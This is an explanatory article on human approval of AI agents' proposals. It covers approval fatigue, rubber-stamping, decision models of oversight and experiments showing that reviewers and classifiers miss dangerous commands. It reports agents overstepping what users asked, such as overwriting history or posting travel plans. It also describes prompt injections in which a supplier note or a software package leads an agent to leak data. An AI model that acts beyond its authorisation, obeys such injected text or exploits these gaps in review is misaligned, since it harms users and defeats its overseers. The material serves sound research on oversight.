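# Human approval of designs proposed by AI agents: when review works as oversight and how reviewers stay attentive

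## What an approval gate is and what the reviewer is shown

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must stop and wait for a person to approve, edit or reject its proposal before the proposal takes effect. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. Most of the direct evidence on approval gates comes from software development. A gate is a form of human oversight, but it protects people only if the reviewer would notice a bad proposal and reject it. Approving a proposal without an examination that could have led to rejection is called rubber-stamping, and it leaves the same log entry as a careful approval.

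Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. It plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is done or it needs something from a person. As an example, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an employee who gives an agent photos of receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claims. When the employer's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive.

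Definitions of an agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations deploying agents, identifies some common features and counts human approval among an agent's components, alongside access controls and guardrails. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, use "harness" for the software that surrounds the model and mediates its actions. The approval gate is part of the harness, so whoever builds or configures the product chooses where the agent stops and what the reviewer sees when it does.

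### Three places to ask

A developer at a web shop might ask a coding agent to let customers delete their own accounts. This one-sentence request leaves open what happens to past orders, invoices the shop's accountant needs, and card details held by a payment company, and what happens if a customer regrets the deletion the next day.

The shop can ask for approval before any code exists. The agent reads the existing code, writes a one-page design and waits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode for this, and so does the coding agent of xAI, the maker of the Grok models. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and suggests skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. A sample plan in Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineers, has four headings: the files that change, the order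 of work, the risks, and the proof, which lists the tests that will show the change works. For account deletion, the page might list a new button in the settings, a new function on the server and a change to the customer table, and further down say that the shop immediately erases the customer's name, addresses and order history.

A reviewer who knows the shop can object to that line without reading any code, because the accountant needs the invoices and the support staff will want customers to have thirty days to come back. The reviewer may also notice that the page doesn't mention the payment company. Nothing has happened yet, so there is nothing to undo, and a rejection takes minutes: the developer types two sentences and the agent revises the page. Anthropic sets a demanding standard for approval: an engineer who never saw the conversation could build the change from the page alone. Even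 a page that meets this standard gives no assurance about the code, because some faults arise only when the agent writes it.

The approval screen also combines the decision to accept a design with the decision about how closely to supervise the work. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, a developer can accept the plan and let the agent continue without routine questions, accept it and review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning. A developer who has thought hard about the design may not have thought about supervision at all.

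While it works, the agent can ask for approval again, one action at a time, through requests called permission prompts. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent may read files freely but needs approval for most file edits, shell commands and network access. The shop's developer sees a single proposed action, such as a command to install a library, run the tests or alter the customer table, and has to remember how it fits into the larger job.

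Some actions that a prompt asks about are easier to undo than others. A newly installed library is easy to remove. The command that alters the customer table does little harm to a test copy but could wreck the live shop, and the two versions may differ only in the name of the database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm in coding sessions from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file at 0 and deleting rows from a production database that real customers depend on at 7. Rejecting a single action takes seconds, and the agent can look for another route. But the prompt is a poor way to correct a design, because a developer who realises at the thirtieth prompt that the shop must keep its invoices has already let the agent build much of the wrong thing.

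At the end of the job, the agent presents a diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. For account deletion, it might run to about 900 lines in fifteen files, many of them tests. The reviewer now has the implementation instead of a description, and can in principle find any fault in it, including a query that erases the wrong customer. But the design is no longer on one page. The loss of the order history may follow from three lines in a file about database tables, and the forgotten payment company does not appear in the diff at all.

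Until someone merges the change into the shop's main code, the developer can discard it and lose only the work. But this doesn't undo anything the agent's commands did outside the code, and once the feature is live, removing it doesn't restore accounts that customers have already used it to delete. According to Anthropic, rejecting a change also leads to slow rework when the finished diff is the first thing the reviewer sees. An agent can rewrite 900 lines much faster than a person, which weakens that argument somewhat, but the reviewer still has to read the second version. The lesson recommends storing the approved design next to the code so that the reviewer can check the diff against it.

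Teams can choose how many of these stops to use. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action; a person approves significant steps, such as any write to a database; the agent asks a person only at critical steps, such as deleting a database, or when something fails; or a person only observes, with a possible audit afterwards. It advises requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

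Practice has moved away from having a person approve every action. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started by default in a mode where a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. The person resumes reviewing actions if the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high and the change touches production systems. For everyday work on those plans, people now mostly review the design and the diff.

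### What the approval is for

A reviewer's approval can serve several purposes, and a gate that serves one well may not serve another at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea of a "human in the loop" to separate traditions. In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, a person who authorises a consequential action; and in machine learning, a user whose responses serve as training data.

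Most people think of approval as a way to catch errors. If the agent's query erases the wrong customer, a colleague, a test or another AI system might find the mistake as well as the developer does. But checking can't settle whether the shop wants the thirty-day grace period, because that is a preference. Anthropic makes this distinction for its own agents, which can close some gaps in a plan by research but need the user to answer questions of preference or intent. The best reviewer for those questions may be the shop's owner, even though the owner can't read code.

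Authorising a risk is a separate matter. The command that alters the live customer table may be correct and still fail halfway, so someone with the authority to accept that risk has to do so. Zhu and Cai distinguish between the party that delegates the task, the operator who approves actions on that party's behalf, and the people who bear the consequences. In the shop these are the owner, the developer and the customers. A developer may have the password for the live database without having the authority to put it at risk, which is one reason to send riskier designs to someone more senior, as in Anthropic's lesson. The customers don't approve the design, and Zhu and Cai argue that people affected in this way need their own channels for being notified, complaining and obtaining a remedy.

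Finally, an approval makes someone responsible for the decision by attaching their name to it. This is the easiest purpose to satisfy on paper, because the log entry exists whether or not the person looked at the design.

### When an approval is more than a formality

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on computer science, psychology, law and philosophy to set out what the person at the gate needs. They take reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and hold that a person is effective in it if and only if they meet four conditions. The person must have *causal power*, meaning some action open to them would make a relevant difference. They must have *epistemic access*, meaning they know enough to recognise the risk and choose that action. They must have *self-control*, so that they can decide on the action, follow through and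 keep their attention on the job. They must also have *fitting intentions*, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

Causal power at a gate is the power to refuse. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on the reviewer's decision. If the shop's manager will merge the account-deletion code on Friday whatever the developer thinks of it, the developer's power to refuse is a pseudo-option. If refusing is only unpleasant because it delays the release, the option is still real. Zhu and Cai similarly note that the presence of a takeover button does not prove effective control.

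The reviewer's access to the facts depends heavily on what the gate displays. A developer who sees a command that alters "the customer table", without a database name, cannot tell which database would change, however alert they are. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. They leave competence out of the definition because it affects oversight through the other conditions. A competent reviewer is more likely to understand the situation and use their power well. Time also has an indirect effect. A reviewer may not be able to understand a warning in a few seconds, and they lose the power to intervene if the chance lasts only a moment. An agent that waits at the gate removes the second problem, but the reviewer's deadlines can still limit the time they have to understand the request.

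Coding agents most obviously strain the condition of motive, because the reviewer is usually also the customer for the work. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one person must both guard against unfair rankings and invite the strongest candidates. The shop's developer wants the feature finished but is also the person who is supposed to hold it up. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations separate the roles, so that nobody reviews output if they benefit from its approval. Accountability can help, because people who expect to explain their decisions may look harder, but it can backfire if only rejections require a written report, because approving then takes less work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops and the psychology of work, adds that a motivating and satisfying job could make reviewers more likely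 to have fitting intentions, although no interface can correct bad ones.

These conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave it to the context how much of each is enough. On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A developer who approved a command with no way of knowing which database it would alter therefore lacks that responsibility, even though their name was logged to establish it. Legal responsibility is decided by separate tests.

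### What wears attention down

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point where people no longer pay close attention to what they are approving. Suppose the shop's developer has approved forty harmless prompts, most of them about tests and small edits, and the forty-first looks just like them but concerns the live customer table. By then the developer is used to saying yes, because each earlier approval was reasonable.

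Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, can occur even in a short session. Sterz and colleagues note that it is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A related effect is anchoring, in which seeing the machine's answer first pulls a person's judgement towards that answer and the evidence that fits it. A reviewer shown a design that lists three database tables may check those three without wondering about a fourth.

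Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described an older form of the problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate what they can, and leave the operator to do the tasks they could not automate, watch the system, and take over when it fails. But operators lose their skill at the controls without practice, and they also lose their knowledge of the process, which they build up only by using it and seeing the results. They are therefore out of practice when they take over, just as the plant is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without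 noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it an impossible task for the operator to check a system that was installed because it does the job better. The computer takes more factors into account, and faster, so the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge at some higher level whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was not adequate for making the decisions, it is hard to see what the operator should use to accept or refuse them.

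Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to an approval gate. The agent waits, so the reviewer has time that an operator in an emergency lacks, and a one-page design holds attention better than a row of steady dials. The concern about lost skill applies more fully. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. A developer who has approved features for years without writing one is in the same position as those later operators. Mitchell and colleagues base their case against present-day agents on this problem, arguing that overseeing such a system erodes the skills needed to oversee it. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI and from earlier automation, so it remains uncertain how quickly people who review agents'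 work lose those skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where a person rarely has to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

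## Models of when an approval adds safety

### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 proposals, 30 of them bad, and the reviewer rejects 30. A perfect reviewer rejects the 30 bad ones. A reviewer who rejects at random catches about one bad proposal, rejects 29 good ones and approves the other 29 bad ones. Both approve 97% of proposals, so the approval rate alone doesn't measure how carefully a reviewer checks them.

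Distinguishing these reviewers requires two rates. The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false rejection rate is the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects. The perfect reviewer has rates of 100% and 0%, and the random reviewer has 3% for both. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that controls agents, explains why anyone who measures a gate must report both kinds of error. A gate that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is worthless, and one that accepts everything has no false rejections but is worse, because it certifies the defects.

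An approval log contains neither number, since it doesn't record which proposals were bad. To estimate them, an organisation needs some proposals whose quality it already knows, such as ones with planted errors. A rise in the approval rate from 90% to 97% could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at review time as well. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, the reviewer may be paying less attention. This is only an indirect sign, because reviewers also get faster with practice.

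A reviewer may have a low catch rate because they can't tell bad proposals from good ones, or because they can but are reluctant to reject. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two causes, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how different good and bad proposals look to the reviewer. The criterion measures how much evidence of a fault the reviewer requires before rejecting. d′ is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, after both are converted to positions on a standard bell curve, so a reviewer who rejects at random has a d′ of zero. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad proposals and rejects 20% of good ones has a d′ of about 1.7. A reviewer who catches 95% and rejects 48% has about the same d′, because they require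 less evidence before rejecting but are no better at seeing faults.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, notes that the two causes have opposite implications for design. A developer who can't see which database a command will alter needs a better screen. If the developer can see it and approves anyway, the problem is something else, perhaps a deadline.

### The value of a gate

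Whether a gate is worth having depends on how often the agent is wrong and what its mistakes cost, as well as on the reviewer. Let p be the base rate, the share of all proposals that are bad. Let h be the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. A good proposal that goes ahead gains G, a bad one loses L, a rejected one is worth nothing, and each review costs c. The average value of a proposal that passes through the gate is then

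(1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − h)L − c.

Without the gate, the expected value is (1 − p)G − pL. The gate changes this by phL − (1 − p)fG − c, which is the losses it prevents, minus the value of the good work it blocks, minus the cost of reviewing.

If an agent's proposals each gain 1 with probability 0.9 and lose 20 with probability 0.1, running them all unreviewed gives an average result of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which is worse than not using the agent. Suppose a reviewer catches a fraction h of the bad proposals and approves every good one, and review itself takes nothing from the result. The average is then 0.9 − 2(1 − h), which is above zero only if h exceeds 55%. If the reviewer also rejects a tenth of the good proposals, the required catch rate rises to 59.5%, and if each review also lowers the result by 0.1, it rises to 64.5%. A reviewer who rejects proposals at random can't make the agent worth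 using, because rejecting half of them, for example, only halves the average loss.

Whether the gate adds safety depends on what the organisation would have done without it. A reviewer who catches 40% reduces the average loss per proposal from 1.1 to 0.3, which is an improvement if the agent would otherwise have acted unreviewed. But an organisation that would never have allowed that now loses 0.3 per proposal because it trusted the gate.

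Review adds less value as agents improve. If only 3% of proposals are bad, the average gain without review is 0.37. A reviewer who catches half of the bad proposals and rejects 10% of the good ones prevents 0.30 of loss and blocks about 0.10 of gain, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.20. If only 0.3% of proposals are bad, the same reviewer prevents 0.03 of loss and still blocks about 0.10 of gain, so review does net harm even if it costs nothing.

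That calculation fixes the loss at 20, but real losses vary enormously between actions. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for single items, which in that paper are fields that software reads from financial documents. Let q be the probability that the item is correct and r the probability that an error remains after review. Review beats immediate acceptance if and only if q < 1 − r − c/L. Suppose a command to alter the web shop's customer table is 99% likely to be right, and review takes one minute (c = 1) and leaves an error 0.5% of the time. If a mistake on the test copy takes ten minutes to repair (L = 10), the right-hand side is 0.895 and review isn't worthwhile. If a mistake on the live table means a loss of 10,000 minutes (L = 10,000), the right-hand side is 0.9949 and review is worthwhile. The same confidence cut-off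 therefore can't be used for every action.

The same quantities determine how suspicious the reviewer should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula from signal detection theory. The reviewer should reject a proposal when the ratio of the evidence's likelihood under a bad proposal to its likelihood under a good one exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the odds that a proposal is good, multiplied by the harm of a false rejection relative to that of approving a bad proposal. When 3% of proposals are bad and both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is about 32, so a reviewer who rarely rejects anything may be reasoning correctly. If approving a bad proposal is twenty times as harmful as a false rejection, the threshold falls to about 1.6. In the example with 10% bad proposals, it is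 0.45, so the reviewer should reject some proposals even when the evidence slightly favors their being good.

### The off-switch game

In the models so far, the organisation decides when the agent must stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when an agent would choose to stop by itself if its only aim were to serve the person in charge. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth zero. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how probable each value of U is.

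A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so a robot that waits gets all the good outcomes and zero in place of the bad ones. With the same proposal as before (a gain of 1 with probability 0.9, a loss of 20 with probability 0.1), acting is worth −1.1, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even a fairly confident robot gains from waiting. If the chance of the loss is only 3%, acting is worth 0.37 and waiting is worth 0.97. Waiting helps because the human's answer reveals whether the action is good, and asking does not reduce the payoff.

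The proof needs a human who knows the action's value and decides correctly, and it needs asking to cost nothing. If the human's answer has no connection to U, it is like a lightning strike that sometimes stops the robot, and waiting can never beat the better of acting and switching off. Between these extremes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

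σ² × (how strongly the human's answer tracks U) − |μ| × (the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows as the robot becomes more uncertain, and the second dominates when the robot is confident and the human is erratic. The paper's example is a car driving a toddler to preschool alone. The car has no uncertainty about its task and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot less certain than it should be, because it then chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

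Under the noise formula, the human makes mistakes almost entirely where little is at stake. With β = 1, the human blocks an action that gains 1 about 27% of the time, but allows an action that loses 20 only about twice in a billion. A reviewer at an approval gate may not know how much is at stake. In that case, some of the reviewer's errors will fall on the most harmful actions, and waiting for approval is worth less than the formula implies.

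*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files by running code. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code gains 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Older code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly and loses 1, while newer code on version 1.0 crashes the machine and loses 5. Not running the code scores 0. If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average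 rises to 1.75. So an assistant that has exactly the person's goals should sometimes act without approval, even when the person is perfectly rational.

This happens because the person doesn't know the type of code. If the request stated it, the person could approve exactly the two matching combinations, for an average of 2, which beats both policies. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the human can safely decide alone when the AI can pass on everything it has observed. Passing on only some of it is less reliable, because in some of their games the AI's best policy is to ask less often when the human is better informed.

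Today's coding agents stop mostly because the harness makes them, so these results are better evidence about the value of an approval than about how the agents will behave. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) is closer to daily use because the situation repeats and the model accounts for the effort that attention takes. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees. If the agent asks and the human trusts, the action runs as if the agent had not asked, which is the simplest form of rubber-stamping. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the two sides' rewards, an agent that gains by acting more independently can't make the human worse off. They treat those conditions as requirements for the designer to meet, not as facts about existing products, and in their main test a language model played the human.

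### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a similar problem in companies. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate looks for projects and recommends one. The superior can overrule him, but she must spend time and effort to learn what the projects are worth. The two may also prefer different projects.

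Say a superior's favourite project is worth 100 to her, and her subordinate's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If she has studied the options, she picks her own favourite. If she hasn't, her best decision is to approve his proposal without looking, because that brings her 80, while refusing brings nothing and choosing blindly risks a disaster. A superior who has time to understand only three proposals in ten will therefore approve all ten but control the decision on only three. The subordinate has real authority over the other seven, although he has no formal authority.

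In this model rubber-stamping is a sensible response to a shortage of information. The superior investigates less when her time is scarcer, when the subordinate's interests are closer to hers and when he does his own research more thoroughly. In a version where the project loses value with every day of delay, she also checks less thoroughly when the deadline is shorter, and approves at once if their interests are close enough. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs while managers keep the formal sign-off. The developer at the web shop is in the managers' position when the agent writes the design, lists the risks and presents one plan to approve.

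The argument for approving blindly holds only if the subordinate's proposal is never worse than doing nothing. In the earlier example an average proposal loses 1.1, so an uninformed reviewer should refuse everything. Aghion and Tirole discuss a less drastic option in a footnote. If some project would harm the superior, she can refuse to approve until the subordinate gives her verifiable information that the proposal is not that project. A developer with no time to read 900 lines could, for instance, insist on a test showing that deleting an account leaves the shop's invoices intact. This works only if the developer can check the evidence without relying on the agent's word.

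Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in overloading the superior. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, so a company can gain when the superior is too busy to interfere. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) point out in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system has no significant effort costs. When the subordinate is an AI system, this advantage therefore mostly disappears, but an overloaded superior still loses control.

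Athey and colleagues adapt the model so that the human is the one whose effort can slacken. The AI finds the organisation's best project with some probability, without effort, and the human decides how hard to investigate. A better AI leaves the human less to gain by investigating, so the human may "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving the human the final say slows this decline but doesn't stop it. In an example with a simple formula for the burden of effort, the AI's choices are worth 80% as much to the human as the human's own favourite. A human with the final say then investigates successfully 60% of the time when the AI finds the answer half the time, but only 28% of the time when the AI finds it 90% of the time. If the AI has the final say, the figures are 50% and 10%. An organisation can lose by adopting a better AI if human effort falls fast enough. The AI in this basic model either knows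 the answer or makes no recommendation, so the only loss from the human's inattention is the projects that nobody finds. At an approval gate, inattention also lets through the AI's confident mistakes.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

Sending a reviewer more proposals may lower the catch rate, which the value formula treats as fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect for a coding agent. A guard program scores the risk of each action from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run unreviewed, and the rest go to a person. Turan wrote 125 test actions, many deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as requiring a block. The last two groups, 83 actions in all, count as dangerous.

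Turan set the cost of letting a blocked-category action run at 50 and the cost of bothering the reviewer with a safe one at 1. On that basis alone, the cheapest policy is to send almost everything to the reviewer, because the guard can't separate the hard cases. The conclusion changes once the reviewer can tire. Turan assumes that the probability of judging a dangerous action correctly is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C)),

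where load is the number of actions already reviewed and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a load of 25, then loses two percentage points with each further review. At a load of 50 reliability is 50%, and from 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

A dangerous action can now get through if the guard lets it run or if a tired reviewer approves it. With a capacity of C = 25, sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer works best and lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, or about 35 of the 83. Sending all of them lets through 57%, or about 47. With a capacity of 10, the best setting lets through 56%, and sending everything lets through 69%. With a capacity of 50, these figures fall to 22% and 39%, and the best share to send rises to 72%.

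In this model, even the most tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while an action that skips review has no chance of being caught. Sending one more action for review therefore never makes that action more dangerous, but it tires the reviewer, who is then more likely to miss dangerous actions later. If the riskiest actions could always go first, adding safer ones at the end of the queue would do no harm. A manager with a stack of finished designs could sort them this way, but a reviewer can't sort permission prompts because they arrive in the order the agent works. The result also depends on volume. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who receives only 20 requests a day should see all of them.

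Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so the finding that more review can be less safe follows from that assumption. Experiments that track reviewers over a session could test it. The curve also overstates reviewers' accuracy at the start, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so Turan treats the shares of danger let through as lower bounds.

Turan also used a language model in place of human reviewers to measure disagreement, having it label the 125 actions in three personas: cautious, pragmatic and strict on compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, and the majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. If human reviewers differ as much, a catch rate is clear only once an organisation has decided whose standard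 defines a bad proposal.

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), but their paper, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assumes a different curve. Their simulated expert warms up before declining. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, soon peaks at 100% and eventually falls towards 70%. They train a program to divide image-classification tasks between the AI and the expert, taking account of how many the expert has already done, and it outperforms methods that treat the expert's accuracy as constant. If people do warm up, a reviewer who sees only five requests a day may never reach their best, a drawback of very low volume that Turan's curve leaves out. Both models reset the reviewer at the start of each session and allow no recovery during it, so neither can be used to estimate how much a short break would help.

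When attention is limited, which actions are sent for review matters as much as how many. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) considers a reviewer of constant accuracy who can take only a fixed number of cases. It proves that costs are lowest when the reviewer gets the cases with the largest expected saving, and none where the saving is negative. The saving is the expected cost of the machine's error minus the cost of review, including the reviewer's own errors. Ranking cases by saving can give a different order from ranking them by risk. The command with no database name may be the most dangerous in the session, but sending it to the developer saves little until the screen shows which database it will change.

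## Experiments on approving single actions

The models above take the catch rate as an input and do not estimate it. The largest attempt to measure it for permission prompts is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that automated checking would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, in which they worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

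The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

Turan's model of a tiring reviewer also assumes a fall, but its reviewer starts out perfect and never drops below 20%, whereas the testers were below 20% from the beginning. They approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result. The size of the fall is uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have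 been quicker to click from the start.

A team might hope to keep the person as a second check behind the classifier. The counts show how little that would have added here:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier block 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six. Perhaps the commands that got past the classifier also looked more harmless to people.

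### How far the result carries

The testers didn't know the code, so they may have had no idea what a folder contained, whereas a developer at the web shop would know that the customer table matters. This probably lowered the catch rate, but less than it would have for subtler commands, because recognising a clearly dangerous command takes less knowledge of the project.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, which could have lowered the rate too, since people may guard their own database more carefully than a vendor's test environment. But people with something at stake can still be careless. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 70% of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Knowing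 about such problems probably doesn't cause the carelessness, because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly, but it doesn't seem to prevent it either. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people try harder and could have raised the rate. The catch rate in ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

The testers' result is more striking because the danger was obvious, and anyone who read and understood the command should have refused it. An obvious danger also suits the classifier, which Anthropic designed to block destructive and irreversible actions. An earlier version did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Anthropic reports that it missed 17% of them, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the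 user. For example, one user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change but did not mention overwriting its history. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows. The experiment therefore tested people on the kind of danger where that knowledge adds least.

It didn't test well-disguised dangers either. Commenting on the results in August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to prepare for the tests by downloading some model files with a tool that secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. He doubted that any version of auto mode could protect against this. A developer looking at the prompt would also see a routine set-up command.

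Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since the experiment supports a change it was making to its own product. Its announcement of that change reports the results but doesn't list the commands or give the testers' instructions, so nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly. Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to malicious instructions. Small choices in the design can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but a different set of commands or testers could easily have changed the exact figure of 13.6%.

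### Measuring both kinds of error

Anthropic didn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they missed the danger or saw it and approved anyway. If they also rejected about 14% of the harmless commands, their d′ was zero, and their answers didn't depend on whether a command was harmful. If they rejected only 3%, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse permission prompts in real use, their d′ was about 0.8, meaning they could distinguish the commands to some extent but needed a lot of evidence before refusing. Anthropic does have a comparable figure for its classifier, the earlier version of which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions.

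Two smaller experiments measured both errors in people. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

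Participants who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action caught 45% of the unsafe requests and rejected 8% of the good ones. A second group also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. They caught 67.5% and rejected 12.5%. The extra information helped people tell unsafe requests from good ones (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.6), but the median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. A third version used the same facts to state the consequence of the action in one place. It raised the catch rate to 76%, with 14% false rejections and a median of 33 seconds. With 20 people per group, the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

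In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per action on average.

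Participants made mistakes on some actions far more often than on others. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have welcomed the phone call, although nobody had asked for it. If so, their "miss" was a disagreement about what the assistant should do, and paying more attention wouldn't have changed their decision.

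In the earlier example, 10% of proposals are bad and each bad one loses 20. At these rates, Yan's reviewers would make the agent barely worth using, with an average gain of 0.04 per proposal before counting their time. Reviewers given Hossain and colleagues' ordinary prompt would lose an average of 0.28 per proposal, and Anthropic's testers would lose 0.83 even if they never rejected a good one.

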